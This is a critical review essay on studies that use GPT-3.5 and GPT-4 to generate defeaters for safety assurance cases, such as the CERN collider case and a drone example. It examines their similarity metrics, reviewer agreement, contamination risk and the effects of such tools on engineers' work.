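The master's thesis *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (Shahandashti, 2024) prints the full list of questions and answers. The grade looks less impressive in light of this list because some of the questions contain their own answers. The question about how to structure a rebutting defeater includes the explanation that it is a predicate associated with a claim, preceded by "Unless". The model answered that it is a predicate that challenges the claim, preceded by "Unless". The questions about undermining and undercutting defeaters reveal just as much of their answers.

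The model's own samples are more informative. In one, the inference rule is that a bridge can support 50 tons if it passes a load test, and the defeater is that the test may not simulate real conditions accurately. This is a proper undercutting defeater. In another, the model offered as evidence the statement that a sensor accurately measures temperatures up to 150°C. Under EA's rules this is a claim, because it doesn't mention any test or record. GPT-4 Turbo imitated the notation well but was less reliable at distinguishing claims from evidence. It also chose these examples itself, and finding the flaw in somebody else's argument is harder.

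### Four prompts and four ways to score them

For the main study, Shahandashti and colleagues picked eight fragments of the collider case at random. They added a ninth from a case for Canadian air traffic control, whose claim is that aircraft in the same airspace do not share an identification code for longer than a tolerable time. The experts had written 20 defeaters for these nine fragments. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the fragments without the defeaters, using the four versions of the prompt described earlier.

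The researchers then calculated three similarity scores between the model's output and the reference text. String matching compares the two as sequences of characters. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts short runs of words that appear in both. Cosine similarity compares the words in each text regardless of their order. All three scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the closest match. Two assessors with at least two years' experience of EA also rated how reasonable the defeaters were, from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

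| Experiment | Worked example | System description | String matching | BLEU | Cosine similarity | Rating (1 best, 5 worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 3.89 |

Experiments 1 and 2 had nearly the same cosine similarity (0.63 and 0.64), but the assessors rated the defeaters from Experiment 1 close to the bottom of the scale and those from Experiment 2 as moderately reasonable. Experiment 1 scored highest on string matching, so choosing a prompt by that score would have selected the one whose defeaters the assessors rated lowest.

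The scripts in the thesis show why this can happen. The script computes the cosine score only from word counts, with extra weight for words that are rare in the texts under comparison, though the paper calls the score a measure of semantic similarity. With plain word counts, "Unless the beam loop is damaged" and "Unless the beam loop is not damaged" mean opposite things but have a cosine similarity of 6 / √(6 × 7), or about 0.93. "Unless the beam loop is damaged" and "Unless a cable breaks" score only 1 / √(6 × 4), or about 0.20, although they could describe the same accident. The extra weights change these numbers but don't solve the problem. A defeater about the interlock system will also contain words such as "beam", "permit" and "dump" whether or not it makes a good point.

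The three metrics also give different scores for the same output. For the sixth fragment in Experiment 3, Shahandashti reports 0.07 for string matching, 0.44 for BLEU and 0.74 for cosine similarity.

Some of the BLEU scores are suspiciously high. They reach 0.73 for one fragment, and two people who word a doubt independently rarely share that many phrases. The scripts compare the model's output for each fragment with a single reference text from a column labelled "AC", the usual abbreviation for assurance case. The prompt also told the model to answer in the same structure as the input. If the output and the reference both repeated the claim and the inference rule, that repetition raised the score. Even without this problem, one BLEU score per fragment doesn't show how many of the experts' defeaters the model found, so the study provides neither recall nor precision.

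The assessors' ratings are better evidence, but there aren't many of them. All four averages are consistent with 18 ratings, so each assessor probably gave one rating per fragment, and a few silly defeaters could have lowered the rating of an otherwise good set. Kappa was 0.54, which indicates moderate agreement between the assessors. The thesis instead gives a Kendall rank correlation of 0.89, which measures how similarly two people rank things. Both figures can be right if one assessor was regularly stricter than the other.

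These ratings support few conclusions about prompts. The light-bulb example improved the rating by 1.78 points when the prompt had no description of the system, but by only 0.11 when it had one. This difference has no obvious explanation. Shahandashti suspects that the descriptions were badly structured, but with nine fragments, chance could also explain some of it.

These results seem to contradict CoDefeater's, but the two studies measured different things. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, found most of the experts' defeaters for the collider, while the York assessors considered GPT-4 Turbo's defeaters largely unreasonable in the two experiments without a worked example. Gohar and Lutz looked for the experts' defeaters anywhere in the output, whereas the York assessors judged the output as a whole. A long list containing most of the experts' defeaters and many unreasonable ones could produce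 both results. The inputs differed too, so the two studies can't show which method is better.

The thesis also criticizes GPT-4 Turbo for sometimes generating fewer defeaters than the reference case contains, and suggests a rule for estimating the right number. Graydon and Lehman ask what the right number is. Their question is reasonable because an expert who stopped after two defeaters for a claim did not establish that there are only two.

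### Almost all of the 20 are rebutting defeaters

In the original cases, every defeater's label starts with a D, whatever its kind. The York researchers sorted the 20 defeaters by kind themselves and counted 16 rebutting, two undermining and two undercutting. Two of the 16 rebutting defeaters have identical wording.

The two defeaters labelled undermining don't fit the definition. One of them challenges the claim that the magnets that dilute the beam will activate within 18 microseconds of a dump signal, on the grounds that a malfunction in the magnets or their power connection may stop them from activating. If that happens, the claim is false however good the evidence for it was, so this is a rebutting defeater. According to the thesis, the defeater and a piece of evidence both follow the claim in the diagram, and the researchers treated the defeater as a doubt about that evidence. The other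 defeater is nearly the same sentence about a different set of magnets. An undermining defeater would attack the evidence itself, for example "But the timing record comes from a different model of magnet".

The two undercutting defeaters are from the same fragment. The first is that communication between the subsystems may fail. This would undercut a rule that the collider is safe if each subsystem works, because the subsystems could all work and still fail to pass on the signal. The second, that undiagnosed events led to a spurious beam dump, is harder to classify without seeing the rule it applies to.

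By the standard definitions, there may be 18 rebutting defeaters, one or two undercutting ones and no undermining ones. The closest to a doubt about evidence, which is labelled rebutting, is that critical components may show a misleading status and appear to be online. It would be an undermining defeater if the argument relied on those status readings.

Some of the reference defeaters are also very easy to match. One claim is that the interlock system will transmit the loss of a permit in less than 100 microseconds. A reference defeater is that the transmission may be too slow, meaning not less than 100 microseconds. A program could have generated this defeater by adding "Unless" and "not" to the claim. Gohar and colleagues later criticized defeaters that amount to "Unless it doesn't work", and their criticism applies to this list too.

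Shahandashti acknowledges the imbalance and says it makes it hard to tell whether the method works better for some kinds of defeater than for others. CoDefeater doesn't resolve this, because its prompts contained only claims and it didn't report results by kind. The two studies therefore provide some evidence about rebutting defeaters and very little about the others. In the drone example, they bear on whether a model would suggest a failed component that drains the battery, but they don't show whether it would identify, from the argument it was given, that the monitor could be out of calibration or that 80% may not be enough in freezing weather.

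### NASA's objections and the researchers' replies

Graydon and Lehman's review for NASA covers 14 works on using language models to write assurance arguments or look for defeaters. These are four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper. Only eight describe a study of whether the proposed method works. Six of the 14 contain what the reviewers call a replication check, which tests whether a model can reproduce something people had already written. The reviewers give the collider test with complete and partial matches as an example, though they count 58 claims where Gohar and Lutz count 61.

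Their main objection to these checks is that the models may have seen the answers and be reproducing them from memory, because the examples came from papers published before the models' training data ends. The York researchers had raised this problem themselves. Both of their source cases appeared in 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo's training data extends into that year. They reply that they had removed the strategies, renamed the defeaters and rewritten the diagrams as text, so the model would not have seen most of the fragments in that form.

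This reply isn't very convincing, because changing a label from D0031 to R1 doesn't hide the sentence after it, and a model trained on the case would have learned the sentences. The researchers promise to use unpublished cases in future, which is a better solution.

CoDefeater provides stronger evidence against memorisation with its drone case, which the team had only recently written. GPT-3.5 could hardly have memorised it, yet the model again completely matched more than half of the defeaters and missed fewer than 15%. This suggests that the collider result did not come mostly from memory. However, the drone case has only 20 defeaters, and it was an easier test because batteries are a much more familiar subject than beam interlocks.

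The reviewers also object that the examples are small, come from academic papers, and lack much of what real certification requires, such as the material that aviation standards demand. This objection applies only partly to the collider case. Critical Systems Labs considers the case medium-sized, and it is larger than six of the seven industrial cases that two of the company's engineers had described earlier. But neither study used the whole case at once. GPT-3.5 was given single claims and GPT-4 Turbo was given fragments, so neither was tested on doubts that affect several branches. The case is also untypical because outsiders wrote it years after the collider was built. Engineers normally write an assurance case while designing the system, when there is less documentation and there are more defeaters to find.

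Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence that the ability extends to full safety arguments in any domain, and that the tools remain experimental. The researchers they criticise mostly don't claim otherwise. Gohar and Lutz call their results preliminary and say that larger studies with better models are needed to establish generality, and the York group describes the quality of its results as moderate. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls such methods promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement. Viger and colleagues are more positive, and interpret other groups' findings as showing that language models are effective at generating defeaters like those that people identify.

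The disagreement is partly about what a tool has to achieve. The NASA objections are very damaging to the idea of using a model to write a safety argument, which has to be entirely correct. But a model that suggests doubts could be worth using, even with patchy coverage, if it raised one serious problem that the team would have missed. Replication tests can't provide good evidence of this, because the reference list contains only doubts that the experts thought of. The five novel battery defeaters are more relevant, but they came from an extra step that one team carried out on one small case.

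### Would newer models do better?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo are now far behind the best models, but no one seems to have published a rerun of either study on a model from 2025 or 2026. Newer papers do not fill this gap. Rohlinger and colleagues, for instance, use the 171 defeaters that GPT-4 generated for the AI-EA study in 2024. Yu and colleagues used somewhat newer models, but they judged whole reviews of assurance cases rather than the defeaters specifically.

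A current model would very probably score higher on these tests, since it has more knowledge of particle accelerators. It may also be better at questioning assumptions such as the choice of the 10 MHz signal, although nobody has published a measurement of that. The tests would have the same faults with any model, because word counts are a poor guide to the quality of defeaters and a list of rebutting defeaters reveals little about the other kinds.

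Rerunning the old tests would provide little evidence, because the risk of contamination has grown. The collider case has been public since 2023, and the researchers have put their data and prompts online. The training data of a 2026 model may include the experts' defeaters, the questions and the earlier models' answers, and a model with web access could look them up.

There is also little room for improvement on the experts' list, because GPT-3.5 already matched more than 85% of it at least partly. A much better model's advantage would mostly be good defeaters that the experts had missed, and a comparison with the list does not count those unless someone who knows the system reads them.

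A better test would use a private case and report the total number of defeaters generated. Companies could run this test on their own archives by giving a model the version of a case from before an outside review and checking whether it raises the doubts that the reviewers later added. The collider case had only four such doubts, three of them claims that CERN's experts turned into defeaters and the fourth a new defeater about the beam's energy. A team of experienced engineers had worked on the case for three months without recording any of the four as defeaters.

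## Expert ratings of generated defeaters

Researchers can have people read everything the model writes and judge each defeater on its merits, instead of comparing the output with a list hidden from the model. These ratings measure precision, whereas matching a list measures recall. A valid doubt that the experts had overlooked, such as birds attacking the drone, counts in the model's favor. A foolish one counts against it, whereas comparison with a list does not penalize foolish defeaters.

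Expert ratings don't account for the defeaters a model misses, so a model that proposes one excellent defeater and nothing else has a precision of 100%. The ratings also depend heavily on who the raters are and what they look for.

In their survey for NASA, Graydon and Lehman found three broad kinds of evaluation: quizzes about notation, replication checks, and comparisons of models or prompts. The comparisons resemble replication checks because they also score the output against something people wrote. In the 2024 evaluation of AI-EA, people scored every defeater, and the developers of the assurance cases were then asked which ones were right, so it fits none of the three kinds.

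### GPT-4's defeaters for a car and a collider

Viger and six colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, the adaptive cruise control and the collider's protection system. Rohlinger and colleagues, who later reused the data, report that the defeaters covered nine fragments of the two cases, or about 19 per fragment. They give the total as 171 in one place and 172 in another (75 for the cruise control and 97 for the collider), but this discrepancy does not affect the results.

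Reviewers scored the three parts of each defeater (what, where and why) separately. A part received 0 if it was missing or didn't meet the requirements, 1 if it was there but generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Two defeaters described earlier show how this worked:

| Part | Cruise control | Score | Collider | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | It is uncertain whether the "black box" radar and machine learning system keeps a safe distance | 1 | The case relies entirely on the beam loss monitors to detect dangerous losses | 2 |
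| Where | The reliance on a system whose inner workings nobody has analysed | 0 | Child claim 9 | 2 |
| Why | Without that analysis, engineers may be unable to predict or prevent failures | 2 | The argument assumes timely warnings, so a fault in the monitors could make the system fail | 1 |

The cruise control defeater gives only a vague uncertainty as the flaw. The collider defeater states the flaw and the claim better, but it lost a point because its reason assumes an unspecified fault. CERN's experts added a more specific doubt about how the beam's energy is processed, which an engineer could check.

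These scores are debatable, and a reader could easily swap the 2 and the 1. The reason given for the cruise control would apply to any component that nobody has studied, while the reason for the collider is at least specific about which component might fail and what would follow.

The study's main results, with approximate numbers worked out from a total of 171, are:

| Result | Share | Defeaters |
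|---|---|---|
| Concrete information in all three parts | about 52% | 89 |
| Invented content beyond repair | about 5% | 9 |
| Confirmed by the case's developers as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument | 25% | 43 |

The rows overlap and don't cover everything, so they don't add up to 100%. Viger describes the defeaters beyond repair as completely irrelevant or incoherent. A defeater with a mistake that an engineer could correct, such as a wrong claim number, would not belong in this category, so the 5% is not the share of defeaters with an error of any kind.

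By the strictest of these measures, GPT-4's precision was 25%. CERN accepted a far higher share of the experts' own defeaters for the collider, at least 102 of the 105. But GPT-4's list was a first draft, while those 105 came from a finished case that engineers had discussed for months, and nobody counted the doubts that the engineers considered and dropped.

### How far the reviewers agreed

Rohlinger and colleagues used the public dataset to calculate Cohen's kappa for two human reviewers, and got low values:

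| Part | Cruise control | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The value for "why" in the cruise control case looks the most alarming, because it is slightly worse than chance even though the reviewers gave the same score to 42 of the 75 defeaters, or 56%. One reviewer gave a single 0, 19 ones and 55 twos. The other gave a single 0, 24 ones and 50 twos. The agreement expected by chance is therefore

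p_e = (1 × 1 + 19 × 24 + 55 × 50) / 75² = 3207 / 5625 ≈ 0.57

and kappa is

κ = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

Nearly all of the chance agreement comes from scores of 2. One reviewer gave a 2 to 73% of the defeaters and the other to 67%, so by chance they would both give a 2 about 49% of the time. If each reviewer's 75 scores were shuffled randomly among the defeaters, the reviewers would agree on about 43, one more than they actually did.

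If both reviewers had used the three scores equally often, chance agreement would have been 33%, and the same 56% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.34. Some people therefore distrust kappa when most scores are the same. But the uneven scores only partly explain the low kappa here, because with the same totals for each score, the reviewers could have agreed on as many as 70 defeaters, giving a kappa of 0.84.

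The reviewers agreed that most of the defeaters were good, but they didn't agree on which ones were generic. The totals imply that both gave a 1 to the same defeater only five or six times, and about six such matches would be expected by chance. Neither reviewer was simply stricter, since each gave a 1 to at least 13 defeaters that the other gave a 2.

Strictness does seem to affect some of the other scores. Rohlinger and colleagues list the scores for 50 collider defeaters on which the reviewers had mostly disagreed about "what", "why" or both. One reviewer considered the "what" generic in 27 of the 50, and the other in only eight. Similarly, in a set of 42 disputed cruise control defeaters, one reviewer gave ten zeros for "where" and the other gave one. This may be because some defeaters, like the black box radar example, give a description where a claim number should be, which one reviewer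 might call missing and another generic. Training the reviewers on a few examples beforehand might have prevented much of this disagreement. Rohlinger and colleagues also warn that the annotations for "where" are inconsistent or incomplete.

Their paper also reports even lower kappas, down to −0.50, but these cover only the disputed defeaters. Low agreement is expected in a subset chosen because the reviewers disagreed, so the kappas in the table above are the ones that describe the study.

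The two reviewers gave matching scores for both "what" and "why" to 31 of the 75 cruise control defeaters and 40 of the 97 collider defeaters, or 71 of 172 (41%). Both reviewers could therefore have rated at most 41% of the defeaters concrete (a score of 2) in every part. Viger's team must have combined the scores in some other way to get 52%, such as by averaging them or discussing the disputed ones.

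The sources also differ on the number of reviewers. Viger's slides mention three, whereas Rohlinger and colleagues describe two who worked with domain experts, and their calculations use two sets of scores. A third person may have settled disagreements between the two, which would explain both the extra reviewer and the 52%, but this is a guess.

Rohlinger and colleagues interpret the low agreement as evidence that human scoring is too subjective, and they trained a classifier on the scores to replace some of the human scoring. The low agreement could equally mean that the scale needs revision. A part must be both specific and reasonable to score a 2, and the scale has no obvious score for a part that is specific but unreasonable.

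### Three meanings of "valid"

Viger asks in the slides how anyone can tell whether a defeater is useful, including one that a person wrote. Part of the difficulty is that "valid" can mean at least three things. Suppose a model proposes these defeaters for the drone that will search a lake in January (again, an illustration):

| Defeater | Well formed | Reasonable to an outsider | Confirmed by the operator |
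|---|---|---|---|
| IR1 ignores the tide, which could drain the battery and bring the drone down | Yes | No | No |
| IR1 ignores the thermal camera, which could use up the charge during a long search | Yes | Yes | No, because the camera has its own battery |
| IR1 ignores the cold, which could leave too little usable energy in a battery at 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three defeaters are well formed because each names a flaw, a place and a reason. A safety engineer from another company would reject the one about the tide at once but would probably accept the one about the camera. Only someone familiar with this drone would know that the camera has a separate battery.

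The AI-EA scores mostly measure whether a defeater is well formed, but a score of 2 also depends partly on the outsider's judgement, because its definition includes the word "reasonable". The York assessors applied a standard close to the outsider's when they rated how reasonable GPT-4 Turbo's output was. Of these results, only the 25% in the AI-EA study depends on the people who built the argument.

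A defeater that passes one test may fail another. For example, a model might write "Unless the battery monitor is wrong" without saying where or why. The defeater is badly formed, but an operator who remembers that the monitor failed twice last winter would know it is correct. An outsider may also reject a doubt that sounds far-fetched but that insiders know to be a real problem.

Viger makes a similar distinction with the objection about sensor inputs and claim C3150. He first presents it in the slides as a good defeater because it is specific, then returns to it under the heading "Informativeness: Necessary but not Sufficient". The objection is wrong, however specific, if another branch of the case deals with sensor faults. A reviewer who has seen only the fragment with C3150 cannot tell whether one does, because the relevant branch could be anywhere among the case's 317 nodes.

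### The developers as judges

The developers of a case know its argument, but they may not know the system as well as the people who run it. The developers of the collider case were outsiders, and CERN's experts had already corrected their sorting of 27 defeaters, so CERN's engineers might have confirmed a different set of GPT-4's defeaters.

Developers are also the most likely to share the case's blind spots. A model's most useful contribution might be a doubt about something they all take for granted, and they may be the least likely to accept it. If so, the 25% figure is too low.

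The raters also had a reason to be generous. Five of the seven people who wrote the AI-EA paper had also written the paper that presented the collider case, and two of them work for Critical Systems Labs, which sells a version of the tool. It's hard to say whether pride in the case or hope for the tool influenced the judgements more, or whether either did at all. The kappas don't help, because they cover only the scores for what, where and why. A panel of engineers with no stake in the case or the tool, given time to study the system, would provide better evidence.

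Diemert, one of the seven, later described the same 25% as defeaters that people considered useful challenges to real cases. This is a stronger claim than calling them reasonable doubts or errors, because a reasonable doubt can be useless if the case already answers it. The 25% figure doesn't separate new doubts from those the developers had already dealt with.

The figure also doesn't reflect severity. A confirmed defeater about an ambiguous label counts as much as one about a beam that could damage the magnets. Gohar and colleagues propose cards that describe a defeater's severity, or how much it threatens the argument. A rating study could ask for the same information and report, say, how many of the 43 confirmed defeaters led somebody to change the case. That number would be much more useful to a company deciding whether to buy such a tool.

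### Why the gap between 52% and 25% matters

The developers left at least 46 of the 89 defeaters that were concrete in all three parts unconfirmed, which is just over half. This minimum assumes that every confirmed defeater was concrete, so the number is higher if some were vague.

This is not surprising, because GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of technical criticism and could write a paragraph describing a flaw, citing a claim number and stating a consequence whether or not the flaw existed. Graydon and Lehman make the same point using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, speech or writing produced without regard for the truth. They argue that engineers should read a model's output with that definition in mind. They also expect models to perform poorly on unusual cases.

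"Without regard for the truth" seems too strong for defeaters that developers confirmed a quarter of the time, and a doubt doesn't have to be true to be worth raising. Their advice still applies to the form of a defeater. When a person writes a precise objection to claim C3150, the precision suggests that they have thought about the claim. A precise objection from a model is much weaker evidence of a real problem.

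The gap also affects the workload. To collect ten valid defeaters, an engineer would have to read about 19 if precision were 52%, but 40 if it were 25%. Having a program or a junior engineer keep only the concrete defeaters would not solve the problem, because at least 46 unconfirmed defeaters would remain alongside at most 43 confirmed ones.

Most of the review time would go to the roughly 120 of the 171 defeaters that were neither confirmed nor beyond repair. Some of them were presumably wrong, but others may have been too vague to judge, or about something the developers did not know. If an engineer could deal with each defeater in three minutes, the whole list would take about eight and a half hours and yield 43 confirmed doubts, which many teams would consider well worth the time. If ruling out each of the 120 took an hour with the design documents, those alone would take three working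 weeks.

Diemert points out that engineers catch and remove unfounded defeaters when they argue against them, but this doesn't reduce the workload, because they still have to make the counter-arguments.

Concrete but unfounded defeaters are also easy to use for defeater hacking, since an engineer can refute one like the tide in a sentence. Others may become valid later, so the cards that Gohar and colleagues propose record the assumptions behind each assessment. For the camera, the card would record the assumption that it has its own battery. If the operator later switches to a camera that draws on the main battery, a reviewer can see that the dismissed defeater now applies.

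These figures are all for GPT-4 in 2024, working on fragments of two assurance cases. A current model would very probably do better on all three parts of the score, since naming a flaw, a claim and a reason mostly requires following instructions. Developers would probably confirm more of its defeaters too, though it still couldn't account for the camera's separate battery without the design documents. If nearly every defeater scores 2 for what, where and why, the scores will no longer help an engineer decide which defeaters to read first.

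## Engineers using generated defeaters in their own work

The developers who confirmed a quarter of GPT-4's defeaters were judging doubts about assurance cases they had already written. An engineer who is still working on a case has to decide whether to include a doubt in it. The AI-EA researchers also studied this, with eight practitioners who used the tool while developing assurance cases.

### Eight practitioners and three percentages

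Viger reported in the 2025 slides that the practitioners found the generated defeaters clear, concise and easy to review, and added about 32% of them to their cases. About 23% of defeaters came only from people and about 30% only from the model, which Viger takes as a sign that the two complement each other.

Viger's summary doesn't name the model or the systems, describe the task, or explain how the researchers collected the two sets of defeaters. It also doesn't specify what the 23% and 30% are shares of. The full account is probably in *Evaluating AI-supported eliminative argumentation for developing reliable assurance cases*, a July 2026 article in *Empirical Software Engineering*.

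The percentages have two natural readings. The table shows both for an imaginary study in which people wrote 70 different defeaters and the model proposed 77.

| | Both are shares of the combined list | Each is a share of its own source's list |
|---|---|---|
| Found only by people | 23 | 16 |
| Found by both | 47 | 54 |
| Found only by the model | 30 | 23 |
| Combined list | 100 | 93 |
| Increase over the people's 70 | 43% | 33% |

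On either reading, the model adds at least a third to the people's list, which would be a substantial gain if the additions were valid. Viger doesn't report how many of them the practitioners accepted. An invalid defeater, such as the drone one about the tide, would also count as unique because a sensible engineer wouldn't have written it.

The 32% is easier to interpret, but it doesn't measure the model's precision. Some of the other 68% may have been valid defeaters that a practitioner left out because the case already contained them, and a cautious practitioner may have added a few weak ones just in case. The difference between the 32% and the developers' 25% therefore doesn't show that the tool had improved.

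A study of eight people can show that some engineers will put generated defeaters into their own cases. It can also reveal problems that most users would have, but it may miss rarer ones. If one engineer in ten accepts whatever a model proposes, there is about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that a group of eight includes no such engineer.

The average is also uncertain. If each of the eight practitioners had received 20 defeaters, 32% would be 51 out of 160, and one person who accepted all 20 would account for two fifths of the 51. The other seven would have accepted only 22% of theirs. If acceptance rates varied between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be 32 ± 2.36 × 20/√8, or roughly 15% to 49%.

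### After a first pass

The practitioners considered AI-EA especially useful as a sanity check after a first pass. Viger doesn't give their reasons, but some are easy to guess. An engineer who has just searched the drone's case for doubts can quickly recognise a repeated one, and probably remembers that the thermal camera has its own battery.

The first pass also changes how the engineer should spend the next hour. An engineer might initially think of one serious doubt every two hours and be able to review six generated defeaters in an hour. Reviewing then finds more new doubts per hour than thinking only if more than one in 12 of the generated defeaters is a serious doubt that the engineer doesn't already have. Once the obvious doubts are in the case, the engineer's own rate might drop to one every ten hours, which lowers that threshold to one in 60. The fraction of generated defeaters that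 are new serious doubts also drops, because the first pass will have found some of them, but probably not by as much.

Reading the model's list first may influence the engineer's own search, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An engineer who has just read that the battery monitor may be out of calibration is likely to keep thinking about monitors, and may never ask whether 80% is enough in freezing weather. The engineer and the model would then tend to miss the same things, which would reduce the benefit of doing two separate searches.

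A team that searches for defeaters by hand and then reviews a model's list does more work than before, so the tool can make the assurance case better but not cheaper. Most researchers in the field also seem to be more interested in better cases. Effectiveness was a motive for using language models in 12 of the 14 works that Graydon and Lehman surveyed, and cost was a motive in only six. Graydon and Lehman doubt that models would cut costs much anyway, since they mostly save typing. But teams with tight deadlines will be tempted to skip the manual search, even though the practitioners preferred to do it before reviewing the model's list.

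### False doubts as safe mistakes

In Viger's view, an invented defeater creates false doubt, not false confidence, so an engineer who misses the mistake will at worst order an unnecessary test or precaution. This is a good reason to let a model look for doubts before letting it write arguments. But it covers only invented defeaters, and a model can also leave out real ones. A list of forty doubts about the drone might not mention the cold. Viger recognises this kind of risk in a related use of language models, finding the parts of an assurance case that a system update affects. The slides list both irrelevant suggestions and missed critical nodes as risks of that use, but for defeaters they list only invented ones. An omission does harm only if the long list leads the team to stop searching sooner than it would have without the model.

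The argument that false doubts cannot produce false confidence also depends on the deductive reading of defeaters, under which refuting a false doubt leaves confidence unchanged. Under the eliminative reading, a team that refuted thirty invented doubts about tides and nonexistent sensors would become more confident in the drone without learning anything about it. An assessor who takes a long list of closed defeaters as a sign of thoroughness makes the same mistake less formally.

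Extra caution can also be dangerous. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, an Assurance 2.0 safety case is not complete until its developers have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. If the argument is unsupported, they may have to modify the system or, if it is already in service, take it offline. Either step could do harm if the doubt is false. A bigger battery makes the drone heavier, so it hits harder if it falls. If the drone is grounded when it is about to search the lake for a missing person, that person could die. Viger's argument works best for systems that are safe when they are off, such as the collider, where a needless day of downtime is expensive but doesn't hurt anyone.

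The same paper points out that the order in which people tackle defeaters can greatly affect the time and effort required. A team that works down a model's list from the top might start on the doubt about the tide on Monday and not reach the one about the cold until Friday. Sorting the list by severity would help, but someone has to judge the severity first, and a false doubt can look severe until an engineer checks it.

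### Displaced thinking

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, worries less about false defeaters than about the people reading them. Bloomfield asks whether good assurance cases come about despite people's struggle to write them or because of it. Automation is welcome if the struggle is just a nuisance, but if it is how engineers come to understand their system, a tool that spares them the effort may leave them with a tidy document and a poorer grasp of the risks. Bloomfield cites Britain's nuclear safety principles, which treat a safety case as a way of showing understanding.

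Bloomfield tried ChatGPT and Gemini Pro as sources of defeaters and warned that the exercise can "displace actual thinking effort" and is "somewhat addictive". Bloomfield also warned that the models' suggestions are persuasive and swamp the key issues, and that people scrutinise the case less. On the positive side, Bloomfield found that talking with the models helped understanding and that using two provided a second opinion.

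These are one expert's impressions, not measurements. But Bloomfield helped create today's notations for assurance cases and isn't hostile to automation. In the same talk, Bloomfield predicted that engineers will one day have to justify not using AI, just as they now have to justify using it.

How much understanding a team loses by using a model depends on which part of the work produces that understanding. Bloomfield's hypothesis is that both searching for defeaters and dealing with them build it. A model that generates the cold-weather doubt does part of the search. The engineer still has to find out where the 80% figure came from, look up how the battery behaves at −10°C and decide whether to narrow the claim. An engineer who does this will know the battery well, even if the doubt came from a model. One who also uses the model to write the answer will learn much less, so it seems wise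 not to use it for that step.

Engineers may still lose something by not searching for doubts themselves. To think of a doubt unaided, an engineer has to imagine the whole flight and how its parts affect each other. Scheffers, in *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement*, studied people doing a related task and found it cognitively demanding because they had to make several interdependent decisions at once, such as how to define a legal concept and how abstract to be. Reading a list of separate objections gives an engineer little practice at thinking through such connections. Researchers could measure the loss by taking the documents away afterwards and asking engineers how the argument would change if the drone's next mission were in the mountains.

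### A bow-tie for generated defeaters

Critical Systems Labs and the University of Toronto have adapted a tool from safety engineering to organise worries like these. Six people from the company wrote *Balancing the Risks and Benefits of Using Large Language Models to Support Assurance Case Development* (2025) with Viger. Their slides describe the "bow-tie framework" as a way to document and analyse the risks and benefits of language models in assurance tasks.

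An ordinary bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, where the knot would be. Its possible causes fan out to the left and its consequences to the right, and engineers draw barriers on the lines in between. A simple one for the drone team could contain the following (the entries are an illustration):

| Position | Entry | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model omits the doubt about cold weather | Engineers search the case before using the model |
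| Cause | An engineer rejects the doubt along with many poor ones | A second engineer rechecks some of the rejections |
| Cause | The team runs out of time before reaching it | The team reviews the most severe defeaters first |
| Central event | Nobody properly examines the doubt about cold weather | |
| Consequence | The battery runs low over the lake | An alarm orders the drone to land early |
| Consequence | The drone falls | The route stays away from people |

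Whether false doubts look harmless depends largely on the choice of central event. If the event is that an engineer believes an invented safety claim, a tool that only asks questions hardly appears among the causes. If it is the event in the table, false doubts contribute to two of the three causes, because they take up engineers' time and get them into the habit of rejecting doubts. Deciding which event to worry about may be the most useful part of drawing the diagram.

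Viger concludes that using the model to support existing methods rather than replace them can minimise the risks of generating defeaters. This corresponds to the first barrier in the table, which doesn't address wrongly rejected doubts. A diagram can't show whether any of the barriers would work.

### Supervision, checklists and a controlled comparison

Deciding which defeaters to reject is a skill, and people who are good at thinking of doubts may lack it. The experiments that Graydon and Lehman call for would therefore have to test the people and the model together. Graydon and Lehman's 14 questions about how language models would affect safety work include whether engineers would still notice counterevidence and counterarguments, and what would happen to the total cost of certification.

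The eight practitioners found the defeaters easy to review, but they may not have reviewed them accurately. For example, if ten of 40 generated defeaters were valid, one engineer might keep all ten and three poor ones, while another might keep five valid ones and eight poor ones. Both would have added 13 of the 40, close to the 32% added in the user study, but the second would have rejected five valid defeaters. Viger doesn't report any check on the defeaters that the practitioners rejected.

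Engineers already use checklists to review assurance cases. A checklist of common defeaters, which Graydon and Lehman suggest as an alternative to a model, might include these questions for the drone:

- Has anyone checked the instrument behind this reading?
- Does this record belong to this particular drone?
- Under what conditions does this figure hold?
- Do two branches of the argument depend on the same component?

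An attentive engineer using these four questions would find the calibration doubt, the mismatched serial number, the cold weather and the monitor that both permits the flight and triggers the emergency landing, but not the attacking birds. With a checklist, the engineer also has to work out how each question applies, which keeps some of the struggle that Bloomfield values.

Checklists are hard to apply to large assurance cases. Asking ten questions about each of the collider case's 506 nodes means 5,060 checks, or about 84 hours of tedious work at a minute each. Long before the end, many engineers would be ticking boxes without thinking. Tedium doesn't affect a model, so it may make sense to have one apply the checklist. Yu and colleagues did something similar when they turned established review criteria into prompts, although they still wanted human reviewers.

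A controlled comparison should therefore have at least three groups, all of whom first search the same unpublished case by hand. One group then continues unaided, another uses a checklist and the third uses a model, all for the same length of time. The unaided group makes it possible to tell whether extra doubts came from the model or from a second look. Scheffers compared groups with and without language models, but that study was qualitative and exploratory, and answering this question requires counting the doubts each group finds.

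People who know the system should then rate every defeater for validity and severity without knowing its source. They would need training first, because the two AI-EA reviewers in Rohlinger and colleagues' analysis agreed poorly. The case should also contain flaws that the organisers already know about, so that they can count the real doubts that engineers wrongly reject.

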